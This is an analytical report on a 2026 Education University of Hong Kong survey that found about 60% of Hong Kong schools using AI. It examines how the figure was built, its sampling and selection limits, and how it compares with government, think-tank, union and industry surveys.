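# The 2026 survey that found 60% of Hong Kong schools using AI

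## The finding and the school system it describes

In June 2026 the Education University of Hong Kong (EdUHK), a public university that trains teachers, released a survey of how the city's schools use artificial intelligence (AI). About 60% of the surveyed schools use AI for teaching and administrative work, according to Cheung's *60% of Hong Kong schools using AI for teaching and admin work* (South China Morning Post, 23 June). That figure combines roughly 20% of schools that are actively exploring AI and 40% that have begun using it but are still learning from other schools how to use it.

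### Hong Kong's schools

Children in Hong Kong start primary school at about age six. They spend six years there and six more in secondary school, which ends with a public examination, the Hong Kong Diploma of Secondary Education. The government provides all twelve years free through public sector schools, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Education* chapter.

The Education Bureau's *Student Enrolment Statistics, 2025/26* (2026) lists 591 primary schools, 513 secondary day schools and 63 special schools, which teach children with more severe disabilities. The city's 958 kindergartens are a separate category. School numbers change little from year to year (572 primary and 506 secondary schools in 2015), so openings and closures are unlikely to explain a change in the share of schools using AI.

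The schools differ in who runs them and who pays:

| Type of school | Primary | Secondary | Special | Pupils in ordinary schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 33 | 30 | – | 36,628 |
| Aided | 420 | 357 | 62 | 473,852 |
| Caput | – | 2 | – | 1,369 |
| Direct Subsidy Scheme | 21 | 57 | – | 65,984 |
| International | 45 | 34 | 1 | 44,745 |
| Other private | 72 | 33 | – | 42,475 |
| **All** | **591** | **513** | **63** | **665,053** |

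The government owns and operates very few schools. The typical school is an aided school, in which the government pays most of the costs under a common set of rules called the Code of Aid, and a religious, charitable or clan organisation, called the sponsoring body, runs the school. The two caput schools receive a grant for each pupil. Schools in the Direct Subsidy Scheme, which dates from 1991, also receive public money based on enrolment, but they set their own fees, curriculum and entrance requirements. Private schools fund themselves. They include international schools, which teach foreign curricula mainly to children from non-local families.

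In official usage, "public sector" schools are government, aided and caput schools, while "publicly funded" schools also include those in the Direct Subsidy Scheme, according to a footnote in the Education Bureau's *AI for Empowering Learning and Teaching Funding Programme* (2025). Most government figures on AI in schools cover the publicly funded group. These 474 primary, 446 secondary and 62 special schools make up 982 of Hong Kong's 1,167 schools and teach about 87% of pupils. A statement about "all publicly funded schools" therefore leaves out roughly one school in six, nearly all private or international.

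These totals are slightly inexact because the statisticians count school registrations, and a school that teaches both levels can appear once as a primary school and once as a secondary school. When the Bureau sent a questionnaire about AI to every publicly funded school in late 2025, it listed 533 primary and 503 secondary schools, a total of 1,036 rather than 982. The most likely explanation is that it counted most special schools twice, since they generally teach both age groups. The difference is small, but it can confuse anyone who converts percentages from different surveys into numbers of schools.

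### What a school decides for itself

Hong Kong has followed a policy of school-based management for more than two decades. The Education Bureau says the policy is meant to give schools more flexibility and autonomy in daily operation and in managing resources, in return for more openness about how they spend public money. Since a 2004 change in the law, each aided school has had to set up an incorporated management committee. According to a Legislative Council paper on school governance, the committee includes the principal, teachers, parents, alumni, independent members and representatives of the sponsoring body. It has real power over the school, but it must obey the education laws, the Code of Aid and the Bureau's circulars.

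Schools are responsible for buying their own software. The Bureau's circular on its AI grant, for example, lists broad categories on which a school may spend the money (software, hardware, platforms, teaching resources, custom applications) and leaves the choice of product to the school. A school may also commission its own language model, the kind of program that underlies a chatbot, or build one in-house. The management committee must approve the more expensive items. Purchasing procedures vary with the type of school. Aided and caput schools follow the Bureau's procurement guidelines, and government schools follow internal government rules. A Direct Subsidy Scheme school may use its own procedures if its committee has approved them.

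*Measures to support development of AI education tools* (2025), by the Legislative Council's research office, compares Hong Kong with Singapore, where the education ministry develops the core AI tools itself and supplies them to schools through one national platform. As of October 2025, Hong Kong's Education Bureau was not developing or providing AI tools directly and had left supply largely to the private market. Hong Kong Education City, a government-owned company, runs an online hub where schools can choose to subscribe to tools developed with public money.

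At the time of the EdUHK survey, schools were still mostly choosing AI tools for themselves, but this has begun to change. The Education Bureau's *Blueprint for Digital Education Development in Primary and Secondary Schools*, released on 17 June 2026, announced a language model built for teaching in Hong Kong schools and an "AI Assistant" to help teachers prepare lessons. The Bureau was piloting the assistant in science in 2026 and planned to extend it to more subjects from the 2026/27 school year.

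As a result, schools use a patchwork of AI tools. The Hong Kong Future Economy Institute, a think tank, surveyed more than 80 schools and found some using over a dozen AI platforms, according to The Standard's *Think tank calls for AI data governance*. Very few had any system for tracking whether the tools worked. This patchwork also means that nobody can look up how many schools use AI. Singapore's ministry can at least consult the records of its own platform, but in Hong Kong somebody has to ask the schools, and the answer depends on whom they ask and how they phrase the question.

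### The organisations involved

The Education Bureau is the government department responsible for schools. It makes education policy, oversees how schools carry it out, sets targets and monitors standards. It also promotes AI in schools, pays for much of it and collects statistics on its use.

EdUHK gained the title of university in 2016 and is one of Hong Kong's eight publicly funded universities. Its president, John Lee Chi-kin, puts teacher education at the core of its work in the preface to a book of essays (李, 2026), although it has added other disciplines in recent years. Professor Kong Siu-cheung, who directs its Artificial Intelligence and Digital Competency Education Centre, led the survey. In *EdUHK Research Reveals Positive Teacher Attitudes on AI* (The Education University of Hong Kong, 2026), which announced the results, the researchers recommended comprehensive training programmes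 for teachers, and Kong said the university would work with schools to launch such training. The university therefore has a stake in that recommendation, as is common in education research, but this has less bearing on the count of schools.

The Hong Kong Federation of Education Workers and more than 20 other educational organisations supported the study. The Federation, a teachers' union founded in 1975, had about 42,000 members in 2021. It belongs to the city's pro-Beijing camp and became the largest teachers' union when its pan-democratic rival, the Hong Kong Professional Teachers' Union, disbanded in 2021. It also runs its own polls of teachers about AI.

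### What "AI" covers

AI is a loose term for software that does tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making decisions. Schools had some of it well before chatbots. A program that marks multiple-choice answers and picks harder or easier exercises for each pupil may count as AI, and it works by sorting and predicting.

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers train such a system on an enormous collection of existing material, from which it picks up statistical patterns. When a teacher types "write ten questions on the water cycle for eleven-year-olds", the system uses those patterns to build a reply piece by piece, adding a piece that is likely to follow the request and the words so far. The reply is usually fluent but can be wrong, and the Education Bureau lists erroneous,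 outdated and inappropriate content among the risks for pupils.

The distinction between AI and generative AI matters for the 60% figure because EdUHK set out to study generative AI, while the newspaper headline uses only "AI". A school whose only relevant product is an adaptive mathematics program could reasonably answer yes to a question about AI and no to one about generative AI.

Schools also deal with AI in three ways. One is to teach about it. In *Application of artificial intelligence in primary and secondary school teaching*, a June 2025 reply to a legislator's question, Hong Kong's Secretary for Education reported that almost all publicly funded schools had introduced extra coding lessons in upper primary classes and AI lessons in junior secondary ones. The AI module covers the basics of the technology, its ethics, its effects on society and the future of work. Students can learn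 all of this without using AI tools.

When schools teach with AI, teachers or pupils use the software to prepare or do ordinary schoolwork, in history or English as well as computing. In its Blueprint, the Bureau calls this "AI in education" and calls learning about the technology "AI education". Staff also use AI for office work, such as drafting documents or turning recorded speech into text, which pupils may never notice.

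The 60% figure covers the use of AI in teaching and administrative work. If it had included lessons about AI, secondary schools alone would have made it much higher, because nearly all the publicly funded ones already teach the AI module.

### What "uses" covers

Even with AI defined, somebody has to decide what to count. The unit can be the school, the teacher, the student or the task.

EdUHK's 60% is a school-level rate, meaning the share of schools that count as users, however many of their staff are involved. The Federation of Education Workers found in May 2025 that nearly 80% of teachers had used AI to assist their teaching, a figure that the Legislative Council researchers cite. That is an individual rate, meaning the share of teachers, or of students, who say they use AI, whether or not their school has adopted it. The two figures therefore don't show that AI use fell between 2025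 and 2026.

Suppose five of the 50 teachers at a secondary school, or 10%, use a chatbot to write worksheets. If one user is enough, the school counts as using AI. But in its late-2025 questionnaire, the Education Bureau reported on schools where at least half of the teachers had started using AI tools, and this school would not meet that threshold. If instead 40 of the 50 teachers use free chatbots at home, while the principal has bought nothing and is waiting for funding, the individual rate is 80%, but the principal could still truthfully describe the school as delaying AI.

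Under the one-user test, a small minority of teachers can produce a large majority of "schools using AI" when schools are large. If each teacher has a probability *p* of using AI, independently of the others, the chance that a school with *n* teachers has at least one user is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 50, that is 92%. Teachers copy their colleagues, so users cluster in some schools and the true share of schools would be lower, but it can still be much higher than the share of teachers who use AI.

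Many students can also use a chatbot on their own phones, so students at a school that has adopted no AI may still use it every evening.

Counting tasks comes closest to measuring how much work AI does. A researcher would need diaries or software logs to find out what share of worksheets, test papers or letters to parents involved AI. The other measures count a teacher who asked AI for one quiz last term the same as a colleague who uses a chatbot before every lesson.

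A school-level rate also counts every school equally, regardless of size. The average special school in Hong Kong has about 150 pupils and the average secondary school about 680, so 60% of schools need not mean 60% of pupils. A sample with many small schools could also give a different rate from one with many large schools. EdUHK's percentage describes schools, but individual members of staff completed the 1,892 questionnaires behind it.

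## How the Education University survey was done and what it shows

Professor Kong Siu-cheung's team surveyed serving teachers in May and June 2026 about generative AI in teaching and school administration. The team collected 1,892 valid questionnaires. Of these, 1,162 dealt with teaching and 730 with administration. The respondents worked at 163 schools (82 secondary, 65 primary and 16 special), about one in seven of all schools in the city, and at some "other educational institutions". The Education University of Hong Kong does not name these institutions or give their number in its announcement.

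The team also held eight focus groups with 46 principals and senior teachers from 41 schools. Such discussions can show why a school has adopted AI or put it off, but they are too small to show how common either choice is. EdUHK says they produced several case studies of AI in teaching and office work, but its announcement does not describe any of them.

The administrative questionnaires probably cover teachers' own paperwork better than the work of the school office. EdUHK set out to study in-service teachers, and TVB News' *Research finds over 20% of school teachers positive about AI* (2026) also calls the respondents teaching staff. The data may therefore leave out clerks who draft letters with a chatbot every day.

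The 1,892 questionnaires may have come from fewer than 1,892 people, although Cheung reported the number as a count of people. Many teachers have administrative duties, and EdUHK does not explain who received which form. If these teachers could fill in both forms, the number of people could be anywhere between 1,162 and 1,892.

EdUHK published the results on 23 June, six days after the Education Bureau released its Blueprint. Most of the answers must therefore date from before schools could read about the Bureau's new targets and tools, so the survey is best read as describing schools just before that programme began. It can't show whether AI use was rising or falling, because EdUHK gives no earlier figure for comparison.

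### Where the 60% comes from

EdUHK's announcement does not include the 60% figure. Its only adoption figure is that over 20% of primary and secondary schools are "actively exploring" AI in teaching, learning and administrative work. Cheung's newspaper report gives the other figures, with 40% of schools still learning from others and the remaining 40% delaying. Its headline figure of 60% combines the 20% exploring AI with the 40% learning from others. The report also includes Kong's view that adoption is strong by global standards, which is not in the announcement either, so the researchers probably gave reporters more detail at a briefing.

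The addition is reasonable only if schools that are "actively exploring" AI already use it. In the newspaper's account, they seem to be the most advanced group, ahead of schools that are still learning from others. But exploring something often comes before using it, and a school that has set up a working group and watched some product demonstrations could say it is actively exploring AI. If some of the 20% were at that stage, the share of schools using AI would be between 40% and 60%. The wording of the question would settle this, but EdUHK's announcement does not include it.

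Other newsrooms based quite different stories on the 20% figure. The Standard (2026) reported that more than 20% of schools were actively exploring AI, and did not mention the other groups. TVB News changed the meaning twice. Its text described the schools "actively exploring" AI as "positive" about it, and its headline replaced schools with teachers. The headline makes teachers look much less keen than EdUHK found, since the university describes their attitude to AI in administration as generally positive.

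An editor could have used the same three groups to report, just as accurately, that 40% of schools were putting AI off, or that 80% were either putting it off or still learning from others. The newspaper's choice of the 60% figure was fair, since most people want to know how many schools use AI at all. But it wrote "Hong Kong schools" in the headline and "surveyed Hong Kong schools" only in the article's first sentence, so someone who reads just the headline may take a result from 163 schools as a count of the whole city.

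Cheung's report also gives a figure of 61%, which is the share of questionnaires that dealt with teaching (1,162 of 1,892, or 61.4%). It is easy to confuse with the 60% figure or to misread as the share of AI use that goes on teaching. Collecting more administrative questionnaires would have lowered the 61% even if no school had changed how it uses AI, so it doesn't show how schools divide their use between the classroom and the office.

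### From staff answers to a figure for schools

Individual people filled in the questionnaires, but the survey sorts schools into three groups, and EdUHK does not explain how the researchers used the individual answers to classify each school. They had 11.6 questionnaires per school on average (slightly fewer if we leave out the unnamed institutions), and colleagues at the same school will not always agree. A mathematics teacher may know little about what the English department does, and a school may use AI for minutes and letters but not in lessons.

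Researchers could defensibly combine a school's answers in different ways, and the choice can change which group the school falls into. Suppose a school returns 12 questionnaires, in which three members of staff say the school is actively exploring AI, four say it has begun, and five say it is delaying. The school counts as delaying if the researchers use the most common answer, but as having begun if they rank the answers from most to least advanced and take the middle one. It counts as actively exploring if they use the most advanced answer, on the grounds that some staff may not know about their colleagues' projects.

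The researchers may have avoided this problem by asking one person at each school, perhaps the principal, about adoption. That would fit the published percentages, since 163 schools could split into 33 exploring, 65 that had begun and 65 delaying, or 20.2%, 39.9% and 39.9%. But other bases fit too. Among the 41 schools in the focus groups, a split of 9, 16 and 16 would give 22%, 39% and 39%. EdUHK attributes its 20% to the survey, so the focus groups are a less likely source, but round percentages can't show which base was used.

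The researchers may also have used no rule, and 60% may simply be the share of respondents who said their school uses AI. Schools that returned more questionnaires would then count for more. As an invented example, suppose 40 schools returned 30 questionnaires each and the other 123 returned five or six each, for a total of about 1,892. Suppose also that 28 of the 40 schools and 53 of the 123 use AI, and that everybody answers correctly. Then about 60% of respondents work at a school that uses AI, but only 81 of the 163 schools, or 50%, use it. A gap like this is plausible because a school with a keen AI coordinator is likely to return more questionnaires about AI.

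### How far chance could move the figure

Even with a perfect questionnaire, 163 schools might happen to differ from the rest. If the researchers had drawn the schools at random, the usual formula for the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share they found and *n* is the number of schools. The factor 1.96 is the conventional choice for 95% confidence: if researchers repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true share. With *p* at 0.6 and *n* at 163, the margin is 7.5 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 52% to 68%. For the 20% of schools that are actively exploring AI, the margin is about 6 points.

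The formula assumes a very large population, but the 163 schools are 14% of all those in Hong Kong, and correcting for this reduces the margin of error slightly, to 7.0 points. If the base was only the 147 ordinary primary and secondary schools, as EdUHK's phrase "primary and secondary schools" might suggest, the uncorrected margin would be 7.9 points. Either way, if the schools were drawn at random, the survey would be good evidence that more than half of Hong Kong's schools use AI, but it would not be precise enough to distinguish 55% from 65%.

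The calculation is different if the 60% is a share of respondents. Putting 1,892 into the formula gives a margin of only 2.2 points, but that treats every questionnaire as an independent piece of information. Twelve colleagues who describe the same school are largely repeating one another. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the average number of respondents per school and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the answers of colleagues are. At 0, two colleagues agree no more often than two strangers from different schools. At 1, everybody at a school gives the same answer. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. EdUHK has not released a value for *ρ*, so the values in this table are assumptions:

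| Assumed *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,892 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 918 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 453 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 300 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 163 | 7.5 |

The last row returns to the 163 schools. Once everybody at a school gives the same answer, extra questionnaires from that school add nothing.

Which row applies depends on the survey question. Teachers at the same school will often have different opinions about whether AI will save them time, so *ρ* is probably low for that question. But they should agree on whether the school has begun using AI, provided they know the answer, because it is a fact about the school. The lower rows are therefore more realistic for the adoption figure, and the large number of questionnaires adds much less precision than it seems to.

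The table also assumes that every school returned the same number of questionnaires. Uneven numbers make the effective sample smaller. In the invented example above, where 40 schools returned 30 questionnaires each, the margin would be about 6 points rather than 4.5 at a *ρ* of 0.3, and about 10 at a *ρ* of 1.

### Which schools took part

All these margins are valid only if the schools were sampled at random, and nothing in EdUHK's announcement indicates that they were. The university doesn't explain how it chose or reached the schools, or how many declined. It gave more detail in 2025, when it published a survey of kindergarten teachers and said that it had contacted every kindergarten registered with the Education Bureau. The Education Bureau's *Survey on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Schools (2025/26 school year)* (2025), the circular that announced the government's late-2025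 questionnaire about AI, went to every publicly funded school. Some invited schools may not answer, but inviting all of them lets readers compare the number that answered with the number that could have.

News coverage does not supply the missing response rate. TVB News reported that EdUHK "distributed" nearly 1,900 questionnaires, whereas EdUHK says it collected 1,892 valid ones. Both could be true only if nearly every questionnaire came back correctly filled in, which rarely happens in a voluntary survey, so TVB probably used the wrong verb. The Standard reported that the university interviewed more than 1,890 teachers at 160 schools, but the teachers filled in questionnaires, and only the 46 people in the focus groups took part in discussions.

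When schools decide for themselves whether to take part, the ones that do may differ from the rest in exactly the respect that the survey measures. There are several reasons to suspect this here. A survey about AI is more interesting to a school that already uses it. If the Federation of Education Workers and the other organisations that supported the study helped by passing on the questionnaire, it would have reached their own members and contacts first. (EdUHK does not specify what kind of support they gave.)

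Kong's team also had many schools it could have asked. EdUHK's *public engagement* page lists him as the leader of a Jockey Club project on computational thinking (working through problems in steps a computer could follow). It also lists an AI literacy programme for secondary school and university students, and another for students, parents, teachers and administrative staff. All three ran until 2025. Schools that had joined such projects would probably be ahead of the average in using AI, although there is no evidence that the team recruited from them.

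One reason schools gave for delaying AI, a shortage of staff, also suggests that the survey may overstate the share of schools using it. A school without enough staff to introduce AI might also struggle to get a dozen people to fill in a questionnaire, so such schools may be missing from the survey more often than others.

Selection could also work in the other direction. EdUHK intended to use the results to design training, so schools that were struggling with AI had a reason to respond, while schools that were managing well might not have bothered. And 40% of the schools in the survey were delaying AI, so the respondents were not all enthusiasts. Still, I expect the earlier reasons to outweigh these, because schools with something to report usually find a survey less of a chore.

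In the following table, the survey's 60% is assumed to be correct for the 163 schools, and the left column lists hypothetical rates for the other 1,004.

| Assumed rate among schools outside the survey | Resulting rate for all schools |
|---|---|
| 70% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 30% | 34% |

Six out of seven schools are outside the survey, so the citywide rate depends mostly on them. If 40% of them use AI, the 60% headline figure is 17 points too high, more than twice the margin of error for a random sample.

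A small difference in participation rates can produce a large error. If half of Hong Kong's schools use AI, and 16.8% of them took part in the survey compared with 11.2% of the other schools, the overall participation rate would be 14%, as it was, and 60% of participants would be AI users. Nobody would have noticed the difference. If users were twice as likely as non-users to take part, a true rate of 43% would produce the 60%.

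Surveying twice as many schools in the same way would cut the margin of error from 7.5 to 5.3 points but would not reduce the error from selection. Researchers can reduce that error by following up with schools that don't reply, or by comparing the schools that answered at once with those that needed reminders. They can also check whether the participants resemble other schools in size, funding type and district. EdUHK reports no such checks, and it doesn't break the sample down by funding type, so it is unclear whether any private or international schools took part.

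The mix of primary and secondary schools is a smaller worry. Secondary schools make up 50% of the sample and 44% of the city's schools, a difference of 6.3 points before rounding. If secondary schools use AI more than the others do, the sample overstates the overall rate by 6.3% of the gap between the two groups' rates. With hypothetical rates of 70% in secondary schools and 55% in all others, the sample would give 62.5% and the city as a whole 61.6%. A 30-point gap would add only about two points.

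Special schools are also overrepresented. The survey covered 16 of them, about a quarter of the city's total, compared with 16% of secondary schools and 11% of primary schools. They make up only a tenth of the sample, so they can't change the result much. The mix of school types matters more if the 60% is a share of respondents, because secondary schools are generally larger and may have returned most of the questionnaires. EdUHK does not break down the number of questionnaires by school type.

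### What teachers and schools reported

EdUHK gives no percentages for its findings on attitudes. It says teachers generally feel positive about generative AI in administration and expect it to reduce the time and effort involved, but it does not report any measurement of time saved. EdUHK also found that schools need to give teachers more resources, practical support and training when they adopt tools such as chatbots. In teaching, it found that teachers need a better understanding of generative AI and of how to combine it with their professional knowledge when they guide students.

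"Generally positive" could describe 55% of teachers or 95%. It is also unclear whether the finding that teachers' understanding falls short came from a test, from teachers' ratings of themselves, or from the focus groups. A test would be much stronger evidence than self-ratings, since people who know little about a subject often misjudge how much they know.

Selection can also affect these findings within each school. If a dozen of a school's 50 teachers answer, they are probably not a random sample. Teachers who like AI or strongly dislike it have more reason to fill in a survey about it, while those with no opinion are likely to ignore it. The positive attitudes may therefore partly reflect which teachers chose to respond.

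Cheung reported that the schools delaying AI cited a shortage of AI talent, manpower constraints and limited funding. Training can help a school that lacks AI talent, where nobody knows how to choose the software, set it up and show colleagues how to use it. A school short of manpower may have someone who can do this but who already teaches a full timetable. That school needs more staff or fewer duties, and a training course will at first take up more of its teachers' time.

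All three reported reasons are practical obstacles. None is an objection to AI itself, such as doubt that it helps children learn, worry about cheating or concern over pupils' data. Few schools may hold such objections, or the survey may have missed them because the researchers offered a fixed list of obstacles to tick or because principals preferred to give reasons that sound less like resistance to government policy. There are no published figures for how many schools gave each reason.

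### The case for more training

EdUHK's main recommendation is comprehensive professional development to help teachers develop their students' metacognitive abilities. Metacognition usually means awareness and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has not understood a paragraph and rereading it. EdUHK uses the term more broadly, to include self-directed learning, creative thinking, understanding what AI is and thinking critically about how it can enhance human intelligence. It also recommends developing teachers' own metacognitive abilities to improve administrative workflows, which seems to mean teaching them to examine how they do a task before handing part of it to a chatbot.

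The concern behind this appears in another EdUHK project, *Fostering Students' Metacognitive Abilities through Developing Artificial Intelligence Metacognitive Agents by Students*. Its abstract warns that learners may become "metacognitively lazy", relying on AI and no longer checking their own understanding. It argues that students with strong metacognitive skills can assess what the software produces and use it for their own learning goals. This is a sensible aim, but the survey of teachers is not evidence that training teachers achieves it. As far as EdUHK's account shows, the researchers did not measure students' metacognition or compare teachers who had taken such a course with teachers who had not.

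Kong proposed to carry out the recommendation through learning communities, in which teachers learn from one another over time, and by working with sponsoring bodies and schools to bring AI into individual subjects and administration. May Cheng May-hung, the university's vice president for academic affairs, went further and said that teachers must change from "transmitters of knowledge" into "learning designers". A survey of current AI use cannot confirm or refute this view of what teaching should become.

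Some of EdUHK's partners also have an interest in teacher training. In March 2025, EdCity's *Planting the Seeds for Digital Education in Hong Kong's Schools* announced agreements with four organisations, including EdUHK and the Federation of Education Workers, to provide internships, professional development and educational technology. Gang (2026), in *HK unveils AI-focused digital education blueprint*, reported that the Blueprint calls for at least 30 hours of mandatory digital training for teachers and more than 50,000 training places, which will require organisations to run the courses.

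The Federation had also made its position public. On the day the Bureau released the Blueprint, the Federation's president, Lau Chi-pang, said that the 30-hour requirement would help teachers keep up with technology, according to RTHK's *New digital education blueprint earns praise* (2026). Six days later, in EdUHK's announcement, he said that the research would give concrete guidance for carrying out the Blueprint. An interest of this kind is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask and which results they put first than to make them alter the results, and nothing here suggests that anybody did so. For example, most teachers would say yes if asked whether they would like more support.

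Even so, there is good reason to believe the training gap is real. Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank, separately surveyed 1,200 principals, teachers and students. On average, teachers rated their own AI proficiency at 5 out of 10 and students rated theirs at 6.5, according to The Standard's *Students outpace teachers in AI proficiency Our Hong Kong Foundation survey*. These self-ratings show that teachers lack confidence, though they don't prove that students are more skilled. The think tank does not share EdUHK's stake in running courses for teachers.

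The government reached a similar view. The Standard's *Teachers need confidence through AI practice says education chief* (2026) reported that Secretary for Education Christine Choi Yuk-lin promised more practical AI training after a survey in which teachers gave themselves 5 out of 10. The Blueprint already contained the training requirement before EdUHK published its results, so the university was not alone in wanting it.

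Schools that are delaying AI adoption gave a lack of people who understand AI as one of their reasons, which further supports the case for training. The survey cannot establish that courses would help those schools more than a technician, a lighter timetable or extra money would. EdUHK mentions resources and practical support alongside training in its findings, but its recommendations concentrate on training, which a university can supply.

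## Other Hong Kong surveys and why their figures differ

Between May 2025 and June 2026, four other organisations released figures on AI use that cover Hong Kong's schools. The results range from 54% to 95%, mostly because the organisations counted different things (schools, teachers, students or employers) and set very different thresholds for "using" AI.

### The government's survey of schools

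From 28 November to 12 December 2025, the Education Bureau asked every publicly funded school to complete an online questionnaire about AI. It wrote to the school heads, and 1,011 of the 1,036 schools on its list (97.6%) returned one form each.

The Education Bureau published the results the following June in an annex to its Blueprint. By the schools' own account, half or more of the teachers had "started using" AI tools for their teaching or their pupils' learning in 54.2% of primary schools and 70.2% of secondary schools. The Bureau doesn't combine the two figures, but weighting them by the number of schools at each level gives 62%.

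The combined figure would be 60.5% if all 25 missing schools had answered no and 62.9% if all had answered yes, so it hardly matters which schools they were. In the EdUHK survey, by contrast, six out of seven schools are missing.

The answers are less certain. Somebody at each school had to estimate how many colleagues used AI, and in a school where about half did, the answer was a guess. "Started using" could also cover a teacher who tried a chatbot once. The schools were reporting to the Bureau, which pays for much of their AI software and wants them to use it, so they had a reason to round up. But the Bureau also said it would use the answers to plan support, so schools that wanted more help had some reason to report difficulties.

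The Bureau did not survey the city's 185 private and international schools. The rate for all Hong Kong schools would be about 53% if none of them passed the half-of-teachers test, and 68% if all of them did.

The remaining answers give a fuller picture of how far schools had got by the end of 2025:

- About 40% of primary schools and 50% of secondary schools had written the use of AI in teaching into their development plan or annual plan. More than 40% of primary and 30% of secondary schools intended to do so within one or two school years.
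- More than half of the schools had a working group on AI in teaching. Vice-principals led over 60% of these groups.
- In close to half of the schools, all the teaching staff, including the school's leaders, had taken part in training on AI in teaching.
- Schools most wanted further training in preparing materials, catering for different kinds of learners, designing teaching strategies, and marking and feedback.
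- More than 60% of primary schools and 80% of secondary schools had used money or resources from the Quality Education Fund, which pays for school projects, to carry out AI-assisted teaching.

The Bureau also reports that teachers in every subject group, from languages to physical education, had begun to use AI, but it gives no rates by subject.

Judging by their answers about plans, fewer than about 20% of schools at either level had no intention of planning for AI. Six months later, EdUHK classed 40% of the schools it surveyed as delaying. If the two surveys describe similar schools, many of the delaying schools already meant to start soon.

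The training figure does not necessarily contradict EdUHK's finding that teachers need a better understanding of generative AI, because a school could truthfully report that everybody had taken part in training after a single afternoon's talk.

The question about the Quality Education Fund is probably the Bureau's best measure of whether a school has adopted AI at all, because drawing on the fund takes a decision by the school, while a teacher can start using a chatbot without telling anyone. Weighted by the number of schools, the primary and secondary percentages average about 70%. They also show that the threshold matters within a single survey, since at least about 6% of primary schools and 10% of secondary schools had drawn on the fund for AI while fewer than half of their teachers used AI.

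### Surveys of teachers and students

Our Hong Kong Foundation surveyed 1,200 principals, teachers and students from July to December 2025. The Standard reported that over 91% of teachers and more than 95% of students used AI. Teachers rated their AI skills lower than students rated their own.

Our Hong Kong Foundation's *人工智能(AI)在中小学教育的应用与发展* (2026), a set of slides on AI in primary and secondary education, describes AI users as people who "have used AI tools during teaching or learning activities", so a single use would be enough. RTHK's *Think tank calls for AI frameworks in schools* (2026) described most teachers and students as relying on AI tools daily, but a question about whether people have ever used something cannot show that they use it every day.

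RTHK also reported that most respondents came from secondary schools. The Bureau found use 16 points higher in secondary schools than in primary schools, so the Foundation's figures probably overstate use across both levels combined.

The published accounts don't break down the 1,200 respondents into teachers and students, but sampling error is a small concern. Even if only 200 were teachers, the margin of error on the 91% figure would be 4 percentage points for a random sample. Self-selection is a larger concern, because teachers who use AI may have been more willing to respond. If users were two and a half times as likely as non-users to take part, a true rate of 80% would have come out as 91%.

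The Foundation's more detailed results suggest that AI plays a smaller part in many respondents' work than the headline figures imply. It found that 57% of teachers used AI for teaching support and 26% for administrative tasks, while 35% of students used it to search for information and 29% to complete homework and projects. The slides present these as the main purposes. If respondents could name only one purpose, many more may have used AI for each task than these percentages show. If they could name several, little more than half of the teachers used AI to support their teaching, well below the headline 91%.

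Nearly 23% of students said they would find it difficult to finish their homework without AI. About four times as many had used it.

The Standard reported that lawmaker Michael Ngai Ming-tak quoted the 5-out-of-10 rating to the education chief in the exchange where she promised more practical training. That rating likely also came from the Foundation, so the exchange is probably not separate evidence that teachers lack confidence.

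The Federation of Education Workers' earlier figure is lower, at nearly 80% of teachers in May 2025. The Legislative Council researchers who cite the survey do not say how many teachers took part, how the Federation reached them, or when they answered. Most of the teachers used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's chatbot became widely known only in January 2025, so the Federation probably collected the answers early that year. As a union, it could most easily reach its own members, who may differ from other teachers.

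Schools that were delaying the use of AI gave EdUHK only practical reasons, but teachers in the Federation's survey named misinformation, privacy and data protection as key barriers to using AI tools. Teachers and students in the Foundation's survey were also concerned about privacy and data security. Such concerns are evidently common among the people who would have to use the software.

In a second report in September 2025, the Federation found that most of the teachers it surveyed wanted government help. They hoped for AI tools suited to Hong Kong and a platform where schools could share them.

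### The survey of organisations

On 2 June 2026, three weeks before EdUHK released its results, the Hong Kong Internet Registration Corporation presented a survey of 800 organisations. The corporation manages the city's internet domain names and works on cybersecurity. It found that 94% of the organisations had used AI tools, according to HKFP's *Over 90% of Hong Kong organisations use AI tools* (2026). Of those, 63% had no internal policy on AI and 68% had provided no AI training.

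HKFP's opening sentence described the organisations as companies, schools and NGOs that had incorporated AI into their workflows. That is a stronger claim than having used an AI tool, and it suggests that the survey measured schools. The Digital Policy Office (2026), the government department that hosted the briefing, described the survey as covering the workplaces of Hong Kong "enterprises" and did not mention schools among those surveyed. Neither account has a separate figure for schools.

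The 94% figure is therefore almost no evidence about AI use in schools. Of the 800 organisations surveyed, 48 did not use AI. If the sample included 48 schools or fewer, all of them could have been non-users. That is very unlikely, but only other surveys show this.

Wilson Wong, the corporation's chief executive, said that employees at almost half of the organisations in this survey had used unauthorised AI tools. The true share may be higher, since an organisation can report only the unauthorised use it knows about. Staff use of AI can evidently go well beyond what their employer has approved.

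### The figures side by side

The table adds EdUHK's result for comparison. The Education Bureau has two rows because it set two thresholds.

| Survey | Date | Unit counted | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of Education Workers | Released May 2025 | Teachers | Has used AI to assist teaching | Nearly 80% |
| Our Hong Kong Foundation | July–December 2025 | Teachers | Has used AI tools in teaching or learning activities | Over 91% |
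| Our Hong Kong Foundation | July–December 2025 | Students | Has used AI tools in teaching or learning activities | Over 95% |
| Education Bureau | November–December 2025 | Publicly funded schools | At least half of teachers have started using AI tools for learning and teaching | 54.2% of primary, 70.2% of secondary |
| Education Bureau | November–December 2025 | Publicly funded schools | School has drawn on the Quality Education Fund for AI-assisted teaching | Over 60% of primary, over 80% of secondary |
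| Internet Registration Corporation | Presented June 2026 | Organisations of several kinds | Has used AI tools | 94% |
| EdUHK | May–June 2026 | Schools, from staff answers | School is exploring AI or has begun using it | About 60% |

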